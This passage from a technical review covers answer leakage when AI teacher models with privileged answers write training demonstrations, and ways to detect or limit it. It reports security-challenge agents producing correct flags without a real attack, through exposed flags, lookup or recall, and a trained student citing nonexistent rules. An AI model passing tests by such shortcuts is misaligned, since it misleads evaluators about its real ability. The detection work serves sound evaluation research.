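Shrestha and Tessier found nearly the reverse. Their 8B student scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 when the teacher saw only final answers, 61.1% with full solutions and 31.1% with abstract hints. These runs used the tight cap, which may have reversed part of the signal. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the best kind of context varied with the task and the student's size, so there may be no fixed ranking.

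### Agent tasks

The result is very different in the household game ALFWorld. Zou and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's unaided success rate from 10.4% to 87.9% by showing the teacher the full record of a successful run at the same task. When the record came from a different ALFWorld task, the student reached only 34.8%. Records from customer service or phone-app tasks lowered its success rate to 5.4%.

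The other task's record therefore produced 24 of the 77 points gained, and the remaining 53 depended on having the record from the right task. Length doesn't explain the difference between records. When Zou and colleagues repeated a bare list of actions until it was as long as a full record, the student did about as well as it did with the short list.

The contrast with mathematics may arise partly because the record shows how the game works, including which commands are valid, what the game returns and that the player must pick up an object before moving it. Any ALFWorld record contains some of this information, which would explain the 24 points. The right record also lets the teacher judge whether a step helps in the current game. Qwen3 models already have a great deal of mathematical knowledge, so a worked solution adds less new information of this kind.

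Most of the 53 points can't come from memorised answers, because the test games were new. The agent must have learned something more general, such as how to search and in what order to act. The record was not the only way to learn this, since GRPO without records reached 85.0% with twice as many training steps.

The 53 points may also overstate the value of the right record. If the teacher treated another game's record as a guide to the current one, it would have favoured the wrong objects and places. Ichihara and colleagues avoided this risk by labelling their placebo as unrelated. Zou and colleagues also used a different loss, reverse KL on the tokens the student wrote, and He and colleagues' argument about the cap doesn't directly apply to it. The difference between the mathematics and agent results could therefore come partly from the loss. Running both placebos with the same loss would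 test this.

All these experiments trained students on their own attempts. A placebo is harder to build for SFT, where the informed teacher writes the demonstrations. A coding teacher that had read the fix for a different bug would rarely produce a patch that passes the tests, so the usual filter would discard most of its attempts. A teacher that has read no fix is a more practical control, but it solves fewer of the hard tasks. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to train both students only on tasks that both teachers can solve, which would leave out many of the hardest ones.

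## How can a leak be detected?

A developer can search a trajectory for telltale words, check whether the earlier steps support each new one, or measure how much the answer changed what the teacher wrote. The simpler checks find open mentions of the answer and names that appear too early. They tend to miss cases where the teacher uses the answer to make good choices without mentioning it, and the studies that use these checks rarely measure how many leaks go undetected.

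### Searching for telltale words

The simplest check is a program that searches the agent's reasoning and tool calls for expressions such as "hint", "answer key" or "reference solution". It takes very little compute and doesn't need the answer. It would find the open mentions in the output of Yang and colleagues' trained model, and Penaloza and colleagues counted leaks with a similar search.

A keyword search for leaks can also flag ordinary text. For example, Python programmers write about "type hints", and security challenges often mention secrets. A developer can estimate the number of false alarms by running the same search on trajectories from a teacher that never saw the answer.

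The search can't catch a teacher that uses the answer without mentioning it. It also reveals little when a developer forbids the teacher to use the words being searched for, as Chen and colleagues and *From Patches to Trajectories* both do, because finding none of them may show only that the teacher followed the instruction.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, tested a keyword detector on the related task of finding successes in security challenges where the agent had obtained the flag without carrying out an attack. The detector located the flag's first appearance and classified the command that produced it. It marked 29.0% of these unsupported successes, but also 28.2% of those that followed a real attack, so it barely separated the two. The command `strings ./binary`, which prints the readable text in a program, can be part of a careful analysis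 or can simply reveal a flag that someone left exposed, and telling which requires reading the surrounding steps.

### Checking names against the record

The groundedness check in *From Patches to Trajectories* has two halves. One is a program that lists the files, functions, classes and other identifiers in a step, and requires all of them to have appeared earlier:

$$\mathrm{Ents}(y) \subseteq \mathrm{Obs}(h)$$

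Here $y$ is the step, $h$ is the visible prefix, $\mathrm{Ents}(y)$ is the set of names in the step, and $\mathrm{Obs}(h)$ is the set of names already in the prefix. In the invoice example, the agent has seen only the bug report and the top-level folders when it opens `core/text/encoding.py`. That path is in $\mathrm{Ents}(y)$ but not in $\mathrm{Obs}(h)$, so the step fails.

The program uses text patterns to find names, line numbers, error types, command-line options and any run of three or more digits. It would catch the p-value of 0.0184 in a report written before any code had run. It would miss the 15.1 GB of data use in the customer-service reply, because 15.1 does not have three digits in a row.

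The program rejected 13.4% of the curator's proposed edits, even though the curator was instructed to use only names that had already appeared. The language-model judge, the other half of the check, also rejected 91% of those edits, so the program alone rejected only about 1.2% of all edits. This agreement doesn't establish that either half is accurate, because both look for names with no earlier source and could make the same mistakes.

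The rule can reject steps that don't rely on a leaked answer. An agent that creates a new test script may have to name a path that has not appeared before, and an experienced programmer uses command-line options without first seeing them in the output.

The check can also miss leaks. Suppose the agent begins by listing all four hundred files in the project. Every path is then in $\mathrm{Obs}(h)$, so the check won't flag a teacher that has read the fix and opens the right file at once. The paper defines $\mathrm{Obs}(h)$ by what the tools returned, but its program also counts names in the agent's own earlier messages. If a leaked name gets past the check once, every later step can use it without being flagged.

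### Asking a judge whether the claims follow

The language-model judge reads the issue, the full prefix and the proposed step, but never the fix or the tests. A step must meet four criteria. The failing examples here are invented or come from earlier cases.

| Criterion | What it requires | A step that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning entailment | Every assertion is in the issue or the prefix, or is one immediate inference away | "The encoder probably drops the last line", before the agent has read the encoder |
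| Argument reachability | Every file, line number, symbol and option in the tool call has appeared, or is a small change to one that has | Opening `core/text/encoding.py` after listing only the top-level folders |
| No oracle artefacts | The text doesn't mention a reference solution or being guided | "The reference patch changes this function" |
| Continuity | The step follows naturally, with no sudden jump in knowledge or focus | Abandoning a half-finished test to open an unrelated file |

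Checking for banned oracle artefacts is essentially another keyword search. The entailment criterion adds the most, because it can catch a premature diagnosis that uses only familiar names.

The paper illustrates the judge with a bug in moto, a Python library that simulates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A user asks for the rules of one security group and gets the rules of every group. The fix changes one line, replacing a general lookup function with a helper that other methods in the file already use. The curator inserted a step in which the agent looks at how a neighbouring method reads its filters. The judge accepted this step because the agent had already seen the end of that method, just above the faulty one.

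The paper contrasts this with a hypothetical step in which the agent claims that the filter fails because the lookup function matches only exact names. The claim is true, but the judge would reject the step because the agent hadn't yet read or tested the function.

The accepted step still carried some information from the fix. The curator chose the neighbouring method because it was on a list of facts derived from the fix. Without that edit, the unguided agent went to a different file, spent about a hundred steps on the wrong repair and broke an existing test. The prefix supported the curator's choice, but also other choices. A judge that reads one step at a time would see nothing wrong, as with the redirection to shelf 1 in the household game.

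The entailment criterion may also be too strict for auditing finished trajectories, because honest investigators often say that a function "probably" does something before they read it. Wrongly rejecting a step during curation discards one candidate, but the same error in an audit could suggest that a teacher saw the answer when it hadn't.

The judge's verdicts may be less reliable because it ran on the same underlying model as the curator, and that model might approve a leap for the same reason that it wrote one. A judge from another model family would reduce this risk. The curator had only one attempt at each edit, which makes the verdicts more trustworthy because it could not keep rewording a leaked claim until the judge accepted it.

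The paper gives no error rate for the judge. Students trained without the groundedness check scored lower, but that doesn't show how many leaks the check misses.

### Giving the judge the solution

A judge that can't see the solution may miss a subtle leak. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their judge the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply. The judge had to decide whether the reply revealed confidential information that made the problem trivial for the student.

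In the experiments, a student model attempted each problem up to ten times and received feedback from a teacher model after each failure. The teacher was instructed not to reveal the answer. The audit paired one student, Gemma 4 26B, with a range of teachers on olympiad mathematics and a set of language puzzles. The judge flagged at most 5% of the teachers' replies as leaks. It flagged fewer when the teacher had neither the answer nor a solution, though this difference appeared mostly among smaller teachers.

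Comparing how often a teacher gives away the solution with and without access to the answer is more informative than either rate alone. A teacher without the answer can still solve the problem and give the solution away, so only the additional cases when the teacher has the answer are evidence of a leak of privileged information.

A 5% leak rate per reply can also produce a much higher rate per conversation. A student that fails nine times receives nine replies. If each had an independent 5% chance of containing a leak, 37% of such conversations would contain at least one.

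In a separate experiment on the language puzzles, the share of problems solved within ten attempts with feedback from Gemma 4 teachers rose from 19.5% to 46.3% when the teachers were given the answer. The gain could come from good advice, a few complete giveaways, or many partial ones that the judge would not flag. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, since Cupiał and colleagues report no error rate for the judge.

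Partial giveaways are hard to classify, even for a careful reader. In one grid puzzle, which was not part of the audit, the teacher told the student exactly how to rotate each of four copies of a shape. These instructions gave nearly the whole solution, but the teacher never stated the final grid.

The judge also saw only one answer and one reply, so it couldn't tell whether the conversation had already established the information. The groundedness judge, by contrast, sees the history but not the solution. A developer could combine the two approaches by using one judge to mark where a step matches the solution and another to decide whether the prefix supports those passages.

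### Comparing probabilities with and without the answer

To look for influence that leaves no trace in the wording, a developer can have a model score the same recorded text twice, once with the oracle in its prompt and once without. For the token $y_n$ at position $n$, the log-ratio is

$$r_n = \ln\frac{q(y_n)}{p(y_n)}$$

where $q$ is the probability with the oracle and $p$ the probability without it. A positive value means that the oracle made the token more likely.

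Suppose the fix raises the probability of opening `core/text/encoding.py` from 1 in 400 to 90%. The log-ratios of the tokens in that path add up to $\ln 360$, or about 5.9. This measure works even when the agent has listed every file, so it can reveal a suspicious choice that passes the name check.

Zou and colleagues used the average size of the log-ratio to predict which hints would train a student well. They applied it to the student's own attempts:

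$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} |r_n|$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the attempt. The absolute value means that shifts in either direction count.

A large average shift in probabilities doesn't prove that an answer leaked. In one test, the privileged information was another of the student's own attempts at the same task. Failed attempts shifted the probabilities about as much as successful ones, and in a separate set of tasks they shifted them more. A failed attempt contains no working solution, so its effect must have come from something else, such as the mistakes in it. Prompt format can also contribute, as Hossain and colleagues found in mathematics.

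A small average shift doesn't rule out a leak either. Zou and colleagues compared four hints in the version of ALFWorld where success depends only on submitting a key. The hint that contained only the key was the most blatant leak and had a near-perfect aided score, but it produced the smallest average shift.

Averaging probably explains this, because a key matters only when the agent submits it. In the file example, a jump of 5.9 spread over a 2,000-token attempt adds only 0.003 to the average. On AppWorld, the average was 0.11 to 0.14 when Qwen3-4B-Thinking had records of GLM-5.2's successful runs as hints. A developer looking for leaks should therefore examine individual decisions, such as which file to open, instead of the average over the whole attempt.

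Zou and colleagues also tried a more targeted measure. It counts only tokens that the hint makes less likely, and compares steps that a judge has marked as mistakes with the same positions in other attempts at the task. This measure did distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. But a hint can make a mistake less likely by leaking the answer, as when a leaked file name makes a search in the wrong file less likely, so the measure doesn't show whether the student could have avoided the mistake without the answer.

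A placebo, such as a solution to a different task, makes the log-ratio easier to interpret. If the placebo raises the probability of a choice as much as the right answer does, the rise probably isn't specific to the right answer. Even if the right answer raises it clearly more, that doesn't show that the teacher had the answer or that the prefix gave too little reason for the choice.

The method also requires access to token probabilities. If the demonstrations came from a closed model, the developer may have to score them with a different model, which could respond to the answer differently.

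### Tracing where the answer came from

Another approach starts from the final answer and works backwards through the trajectory. Milner and colleagues did this for 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 security challenges. They ordered each attempt's steps and found where the correct flag first appeared. A language model then looked for the first step that genuinely attacked the target.

| Where the flag first appeared | What happened before it | Classification |
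|---|---|---|
| Output from the target | The agent attacked the target | Genuine solution |
| Output from the target | No demonstrated attack | Flag exposed without an attack |
| An external source, such as a website | Any steps | Looked up |
| The agent's own reasoning | Any steps | Sent to human reviewers |

Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9% followed a demonstrated attack. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

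One DeepSeek V4 Pro agent could not download the program it was supposed to run. It called the challenge "well-known" and still produced the correct flag.

To check the labels, security researchers judged 92 cases without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with the verdict in 93.5% of the cases classified as genuine solutions and 86.7% of those classified as lacking a demonstrated attack. These rates do not measure what share of all shortcuts the method found.

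Flags on answers that first appear in the agent's reasoning need checking, because the agent may have derived the answer itself. Human reviewers examined 127 such flags and found that the agent had derived the answer in 115 cases (about 91%) and recalled it from training in nine. In the other three, the answer was leaked or guessed, or its origin was unclear.

The same method can work for demonstrations. In the server task, for example, a developer can check where the p-value first appears. If it appears in the reasoning before any calculation, the teacher may have copied it from the answer key.

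Tracing also catches a case that the groundedness check can miss, where the agent reads the fix in the project's history before using it. It does this by identifying the fix as the source of the later steps.

Tracing works best when the answer is a distinctive string or number. A patch is harder to trace because the agent can write it in many ways, so a developer would have to trace the diagnosis and the choice of file separately. If someone has deleted the teacher's hints from the record, tracing can show that a claim has no visible source, but not where it came from.

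The 16.2% figure comes from test attempts by agents that had not received the answer from a teacher, so it is not a leak rate for training data. Most of the unsupported cases (151) involved a flag that the challenge exposed directly, and 17 involved recall or an external lookup.

### Testing the trained model

When the trained model is available but its demonstrations are not, a membership inference test can be used to try to determine whether the model was trained on a particular record. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, developed mainly for a variant of OPSD in which a larger model is the informed teacher.

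To test a record, they had the trained student write eight attempts at the problem. They also trained eight comparison models in the same way on data that excluded the record. At each token $y_n$, they compared the student with whichever comparison model gave that token the highest probability:

$$g_n = \ln p_{\text{student}}(y_n) - \max_k \ln p_k(y_n)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability from comparison model $k$. A positive gap $g_n$ means that the student found the token more likely than all eight models did. The score for an attempt is

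$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big[\max(g_n,0) - 0.04\max(-g_n,0)\big]$$

Positive gaps count in full, while negative gaps count for 4% of their size. This small penalty corrects for tokens on which the models simply disagree. The record's final score is the average over the eight attempts.

Lu and colleagues reported accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen record from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, the best single summary statistic that Milner and colleagues found for separating supported from unsupported flags reached 0.617.

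The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics and tested on 512 problems from its training data and 512 others.

| How the test scored each record | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The student's loss on the reference answer | 0.516 |
| The student's attempts, compared with the model before training | 0.513 |
| The student's attempts, compared with the average of eight trained models | 0.853 |
| The full method, with only the problem shown when the student wrote its attempts | 0.880 |
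| The full method, with the answer also shown | 0.916 |

The loss on the reference answer is almost useless for detecting a leak because the student was never trained to reproduce that text. Comparing the student with its untrained version also fails, since training on any mathematics problem changes many of the same probabilities. The comparison models account for those shared changes.

The best version of the test shows the student the answer while it writes, which makes the traces easier to find, then removes the answer before scoring the tokens. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of problems outside the training set, it identifies 41.8% of the training problems. That is about 214 correct detections and five false alarms. Across fifteen students in mathematics, medicine and programming, the average AUROC was 0.875.

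A high score shows that the record probably affected training, but it doesn't show that any step leaked, because a perfectly grounded demonstration could produce a similar score. The student also trained on the problem itself, so the answer may not be the only cause of the score. A developer could test this by training another student on the same problems with a teacher that never saw the answers.

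The conditions favoured detection because the mathematics student trained on only 512 problems, and its 126 batches of 32 would have covered each one about eight times. The AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.772 when the comparison models trained on a different mathematics dataset. It was 0.646 when the student and comparison models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. A record that was in the training data may therefore still get a low score because of the training method or poor comparison models.

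### Measuring what a detector misses

Recall is the share of real leaks that a detector catches. Neither the groundedness check nor the judge used by Cupiał and colleagues has a published recall figure, so a low number of flagged steps could mean either few leaks or a weak detector.

A developer can measure recall by planting leaks. The starting material should be trajectories from a teacher that never saw the answer, in an environment that doesn't contain it. The developer adds known leaks to some of them, runs the detector on all of them, and calculates

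$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{planted leaks caught}}{\text{planted leaks}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{clean steps flagged}}{\text{clean steps}}$$

Each form of leak needs its own recall figure. A detector might catch every mention of a reference patch but miss every choice based on the patch that doesn't mention it, and an average across forms would hide the difference. Each figure also needs a large enough sample. If a detector catches 45 of 50 planted leaks, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%.

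Planted leaks should resemble real ones, because a sentence pasted into a trajectory may be much easier to spot than a teacher's own use of the answer. The reply that addressed the customer as John is a more realistic example, because Chen and colleagues' corrector produced that leak on its own.

Silent choices need a different approach, because a correct choice could also come from luck or skill. A developer could give the teacher a false fix that points to the wrong file. If the teacher opens that file much more often than a teacher given no fix, it is following the false fix, whatever reasons it gives. The developer can then use those trajectories to test whether a detector flags the influence.

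With both rates in hand, the developer can correct the raw count. If a detector flags a share $f$ of all steps, and has recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the estimated share of steps that leak is

$$\rho = \frac{f - F}{R - F}$$

When a judge flags 5% of replies and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, the share of replies that contain a leak depends on the judge's recall. That share is about 8% if recall is 50% and about 44% if recall is only 10%.

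## How can demonstrations be built with the answer without revealing it?

Developers can use the answer to steer a demonstration while a teacher that hasn't seen the answer writes most of the steps. This prevents most open mentions of the answer and most premature conclusions, but the steering still reveals some information about it. Other designs use the answer only to adjust the size of training updates, or replace the answer with hints that the student could work out. Others clean up finished trajectories, or give the student less credit when it needed help.

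The main example of steering is P2T, short for "Patches-to-Trajectories", which *From Patches to Trajectories* introduced in May 2026 for coding agents.

### Turning the fix into a list of prerequisites

P2T first works backwards from the developer's fix to what a programmer would need to know before making it. Two language-model agents, a proposer and a critic, do this. The proposer reads the issue, the code, the tests and the fix, then lists candidate facts, each with an action that would reveal it, such as reading certain lines or running a script. The critic deletes any candidate that describes the fix itself, or whose action would occur only to someone who had read the fix. It also tells the proposer what is still missing. They repeat this until the list stops changing, which took three rounds or fewer for 96% of issues.

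The list also includes milestones, such as a script that reproduces the bug, an analysis of the cause, a plan, the code edits and the final tests. A program links the items into a graph, with an arrow from each item to those that depend on it. A typical graph has about 18 items, and roughly two thirds of all items are facts that an agent can learn just by reading the code.

The critic can detect a leak because it is also given the fix. The finished graph still contains the fix in pieces, since the critic checks that the edit milestones together reproduce it. P2T therefore relies on the graph's order to keep the answer from appearing too early.

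### Growing the trajectory

P2T then builds the trajectory a few steps at a time:

1. A blinded teacher, which has not seen the fix, writes two possible continuations of ten steps each.
2. A curator may rewrite one step in each continuation so that it leads towards an item whose prerequisites are already in place. The blinded teacher then writes the rest of that continuation again.
3. P2T scores the resulting candidates, of which there are at most four, for progress through the graph. An edited candidate scores zero if its rewritten step fails the groundedness check.
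4. The shortest candidate with enough progress wins. If none has enough, the one with the most progress wins. Its first five steps join the trajectory, and the process repeats.

The curator sees the issue, the trajectory so far, the original step and the target item, but not the whole fix. When the agent finishes, P2T runs the tests and discards the trajectory if they fail.

Each round adds five steps and allows one edit, so the curator could write up to 14 of the 70 steps in the final trajectory.

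The progress score for step $t$ is

$$\text{Prog}_t = \frac{|U_t \setminus U_{t-1}|}{\max(|A_{t-1}|,\,1)} \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,U_t \setminus U_{t-1} \subseteq A_{t-1}\big]$$

$U_t$ is the set of items that the trajectory has established by step $t$. $A_{t-1}$ is the set of items available before that step, meaning those not yet established whose prerequisites all were. The fraction divides the number of newly established items by the number available. The last factor is 1 if all the new items were available and 0 otherwise.

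A language model counts an item as established only if it finds an action in the trajectory that matches the required one and judges that the action's output supports the item. The model has no access to the repository, so it can't credit the agent with anything the trajectory hasn't shown.

Suppose a step establishes two of the four available items, for a score of 0.5. If the same step also states a repair plan before the trajectory contains any analysis of the cause, its score falls to zero. Without this rule, the plan would raise the score to 0.75, and the method would favour the leaps that a teacher with the fix is most likely to make. If only the plan lost credit, the step would still score 0.5 and could be selected, which would put the leap in the demonstration.

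### The moto bug, step by step

*From Patches to Trajectories* follows one bug through the whole process. In issue 6041 of the moto library, a user asks for the rules of one security group and gets the rules of every group.

The request sends the user's filter under numbered names such as `Filter.1.Name`, but line 197 of the file that handles the request looks up a value named exactly `Filter`. No such value exists, so the backend applies no filter and returns everything. The one-line fix calls `_filters_from_querystring()`, a helper function that parses the numbered names.

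In the first round, the proposer suggested five facts, and the critic kept four. It deleted the statement that the fix is to call the helper at line 197, and told the proposer to split it into three items: the location of the bug, the fact that similar code elsewhere uses the helper, and a plan that combines the two. The plan becomes available only after the agent has gathered the evidence for it. The final graph had ten facts and six milestones.

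By step 22, the agent had read the issue, reproduced the bug and found line 197. Four facts were now available:

- how the neighbouring method reads its filters
- how the faulty lookup works
- how the backend passes filters on
- why the existing test misses the bug

At this point the blinded teacher mistakenly moved to the backend and went on to attempt a much larger repair. The curator replaced one of its steps, which had an empty thought, with a search for how the neighbouring method reads its filters. Without further edits, the blinded teacher then opened the file that defines the helper and searched for other places that use it.

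| Candidate | New facts | Progress | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First continuation, unedited | 1 | 0.25 | 4,700 |
| Second continuation, unedited | 2 | 0.58 | 8,700 |
| Second continuation, one step edited | 3 | 0.70 | 5,400 |
| First continuation, one step edited | 3 | 0.70 | 4,300 |

In the chosen candidate, the edited step scored 0.25 for establishing one of four available facts. Five facts were then available, so learning how the helper works added 0.20. Four were available after that, so finding that other files use the helper added another 0.25. Both edited candidates cleared the threshold of about 0.5, and P2T chose the shorter one. The agent then planned the one-line change, made it and passed the tests.

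The example departs from the method's rules in two places. It describes both unedited continuations as below the threshold, although one scored 0.58. It also gives the first continuation 0.25 for a fact about the backend, when the formula gives that step zero because the same output revealed a second fact that depended on the first. Neither error changes the winner, but the second shows a weakness in the rule, which, applied literally, penalises an agent that opens a file and happens to learn two connected facts at once.

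### How much P2T helped

The table gives unaided scores on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task. The conventional method keeps a blinded teacher's successful attempts.

| Student and teacher | Conventional | P2T, same number of trajectories | P2T, all trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 39.6% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| 32B, GLM-5 | 38.4% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.0% | 37.6% | 43.2% |
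| 14B, GLM-5 | 34.8% | 36.6% | 42.8% |

P2T beat the conventional method by 7.2 to 10.8 points when it used all its trajectories, but by only 0.8 to 2.8 points when both methods used the same number. Any one of these smaller gains could be due to chance, given the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. However, all four were positive, as were the four on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks.

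The size-matched result may be evidence that P2T's individual trajectories are better, as the paper claims, but the comparison also changes the mix of tasks. A random sample of P2T's trajectories includes hard issues that the conventional teacher never solved, and training on those might help even if the trajectories were no better written.

Most of the improvement came from using all the trajectories, which added another 5.6 to 9.8 points. Giving the conventional method more computing time did not close the gap. With 272 GPU-hours, enough for four attempts at each issue, its 32B student reached 43.2%, compared with 50.4% for P2T, which used about 226 GPU-hours to build its data. The extra attempts only raised the share of training issues solved at least once from about 29% to 34.3%.

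The P2T student's successful runs were also about 10% shorter than the conventional student's, probably because it wasted fewer steps. A leak could also shorten runs by teaching the student to skip its investigation, but that seems less likely because the student solved more tasks and spent a smaller share of its file views on material it had already seen.

### What the steering still gives away

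P2T relies on language models to prevent leaks. The critic, the groundedness judge and the model that decides which items the trajectory has established could all make mistakes. The paper's limitations section says that correctness for any single issue is "empirical rather than formal".

Even if these models made no mistakes, the fix would still influence where the agent looks, as it did when the curator chose the neighbouring method in the moto example.

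The fix can also influence a trajectory in which the curator edits nothing. Every five steps, P2T chooses between two blinded continuations, using a score based on the fix. Each choice can reveal at most one bit about the fix, so the 14 choices in a 70-step trajectory can reveal up to 14 bits. In principle, nine bits are enough to identify one file out of 400. The choices probably reveal much less in practice, because the blinded teacher generates both options.

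Whether this harms the student depends on what it learns from many such choices. Checking how neighbouring code handles the same job is a habit that would help with many bugs. Opening one file from a long listing, with no clue pointing to it, is a guess the student can't reproduce on a new task.

A developer could estimate the curator's influence by returning to the same point and letting the blinded teacher continue many times, for example fifty. If the teacher often looks at the neighbouring method without help, the curator has only saved it some time. If it never does, the step probably depends on the fix. This test assumes that the teacher cannot see the fix, so the fix must also be removed from the project history in SWE-Gym's containers.

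### Using the answer to size the updates

RLSD, which Yang and colleagues propose in place of OPSD, never uses the answer as a target for imitation. The student writes eight attempts at each problem, and a checker marks their final answers. As in GRPO, each attempt gets a score $A$, which is positive if the attempt did better than the group and negative if it did worse. The sign of $A$ determines whether training makes the tokens in that attempt more or less likely.

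The answer only affects how strongly each token counts. The model scores the attempt with the final answer in its prompt, giving token $y_n$ the probability $q(y_n)$, and again without it, giving $p(y_n)$. The token's share of the credit is then

$$w_n = \left(\frac{q(y_n)}{p(y_n)}\right)^{\operatorname{sign}(A)}, \qquad A_n = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\operatorname{clip}(w_n,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big]$$

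where the clip keeps $w_n$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and $\lambda$ sets how much the answer matters. Take the equation $2x+3=7$, whose answer is 2. In a correct attempt, the step $2x=4$ becomes more likely once the model knows the answer, so it gets extra credit. In a failed attempt, a wrong step such as $5x=7$ becomes less likely, so it gets extra blame.

$\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 training steps, so the answer can change a token's credit by at most 10% at the start and not at all after step 50. After 200 steps, RLSD's unaided average was 56.2%, 2.3 points above GRPO's. That gain is surprisingly large for such a small and temporary adjustment, and repeat runs would show whether it is reliable.

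Yang and colleagues argue that RLSD is structurally immune to leakage, because the answer can't reverse the sign of an update and training only adjusts tokens that the student wrote itself. This rules out the phrases that OPSD copied from its teacher, unless the student writes them first. But a small amount of information about the answer can still get through, because the overall change to the model's weights is a sum over many tokens, and changing how much each token counts can change the direction of that sum even if no sign flips. For example, if a correct attempt states the answer before deriving it, the informed model may find those tokens more likely and give the guess slightly more credit.

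With RLSD, as with GRPO, the student also learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, however much the answer would have helped. Most developers reveal answers so that the student can learn from such problems.

### Giving the teacher hints that the student could work out

Another approach is to give the teacher privileged information that the student can, in principle, find for itself. *ViCuR* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images and videos. The teacher gets a written description of the relevant visual evidence, such as a geometric relation in a diagram, instead of the answer. The student doesn't get this description, but it sees the same image or video. *ViCuR* also adds a small module to the student that gathers visual information before the student starts to write.

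These are average unaided scores on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 60.8% |
| OPSD with answers | 44.9% | 58.2% |
| OPSD with visual cues (ViCuR) | 46.1% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 65.4% |

ViCuR, which uses visual cues as hints, beat answer-based OPSD by about 1.2 points at both sizes, although the two methods also differ in the student's architecture. The larger ViCuR student still scored below the untrained model, and GRPO did better than either form of OPSD.

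The theoretical argument for the cues uses the same mutual information as the analysis of OPSD. If the cue $S$ follows entirely from the student's input $X$, it adds no information beyond that input:

$$S = f(X) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(V; S \mid X) = 0$$

Here $V$ is the teacher's next token, and the attempt so far is also available to both sides. Tian and colleagues note that real cues don't quite meet this condition, because an external model or a person may write them. They expect cues to reduce the gap "rather than eliminating it entirely".

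A larger problem is that the same argument would also justify revealing the answer. The solution to a well-posed geometry problem follows entirely from the diagram and the question, so it too has no mutual information with the teacher's next token once the input is known. Whether a hint is acceptable depends instead on whether the student can work it out from the input. Reading a marked angle from a diagram is usually easy, but calculating an unmarked one may be the whole problem. In that case, a hint that gives the angle would leak the answer even though it describes something in the diagram.

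Even a well-chosen cue reveals to the teacher which part of the picture matters. Without the cue, a student looking at a crowded chart may not know where to look, much as the agent may not know which of moto's files to choose.

### Cleaning up the finished trajectory

Developers can also let a model edit a trajectory after the task is over. *EvoIn* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this to teach an agent better working habits. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly revised the agent's scaffold (its instructions and tools) and kept the version that worked best for each kind of task. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B attempted training tasks with the improved scaffold, then trained on its fully correct attempts so that it could work the same way under its original scaffold.

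The privileged information here is mostly the improved instructions, which the student won't have at test time. A rewriting model removes references to them. In one case, it replaced a sentence that cited a numbered rule for short documents with "The document is short, so I can read it in full" and kept the action that followed. The pipeline then reruns the edited trajectory in the original scaffold so the observations are real. If automatic checks find a fault, a repair editor tries once to correct it, and a separate checker decides whether to keep the result.

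The table shows how often the trained model fully solved a task under its original scaffold, without the improved instructions. No training data came from the six benchmarks in the last column.

| Training | Familiar kinds of task | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| Successful attempts under the original scaffold | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| Attempts under the improved scaffold, not rewritten | 45.0% | 19.7% |
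| Attempts under the improved scaffold, rewritten | 46.8% | 28.2% |

Rewriting made little difference on familiar tasks but accounted for nearly all the gain on the other benchmarks. Without it, the student cited rules that didn't exist, called missing tools and ran out of turns on 19.4% of those tasks, compared with 6.1% after rewriting. In one example, the student began with a check "as mandated in step 0", although it had received no such instruction. The scores on familiar tasks may be slightly high, because Dou and colleagues also used those test tasks to choose the improved scaffold.

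The first rewriting model receives the reference answer, but the repair editor and the final checker don't. Its instructions allow it to use the answer only to make sure that its edits don't change the meaning of the agent's answer. As with other teacher models told to hide the answer, this rule can more easily keep the model from quoting the answer than keep the answer from influencing its edits.

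The rewriting model can delete failed searches and narrow an over-long read to the lines that contain the evidence. One example in its instructions narrows a broad read to lines 48 to 55. This edit is reasonable if an earlier search pointed to those lines. Otherwise, the student learns to open exactly the right passage for no visible reason.

Withholding the reference answer from the repair editor doesn't prevent leakage either. The editor sees the whole trajectory, and it receives only fully correct attempts, so the last step already contains the right answer.

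The developers also found that automatic checks at first missed trajectories that were unfit for training. They tested the pipeline on ten trajectories, and the first version's output passed every check of format, tools and final answers, but when they read it, only one trajectory was fit for training. After several revisions, eight were fit, and the pipeline flagged the other two for another attempt. The final figure is probably optimistic because they used the same ten trajectories throughout.

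### Giving less credit for success with help

*CAPF* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a student that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. During training, the student can submit a draft answer to a language model that sees the reference answer and replies with one short sentence about what is wrong. The student then revises its own work, whereas in *Rollout-Time Intervention* a corrector rewrites the failed step for it.

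If the revised answer is correct, the steps after the feedback get full credit, and the earlier ones get less. The credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = R\,\rho^{N_t}$$

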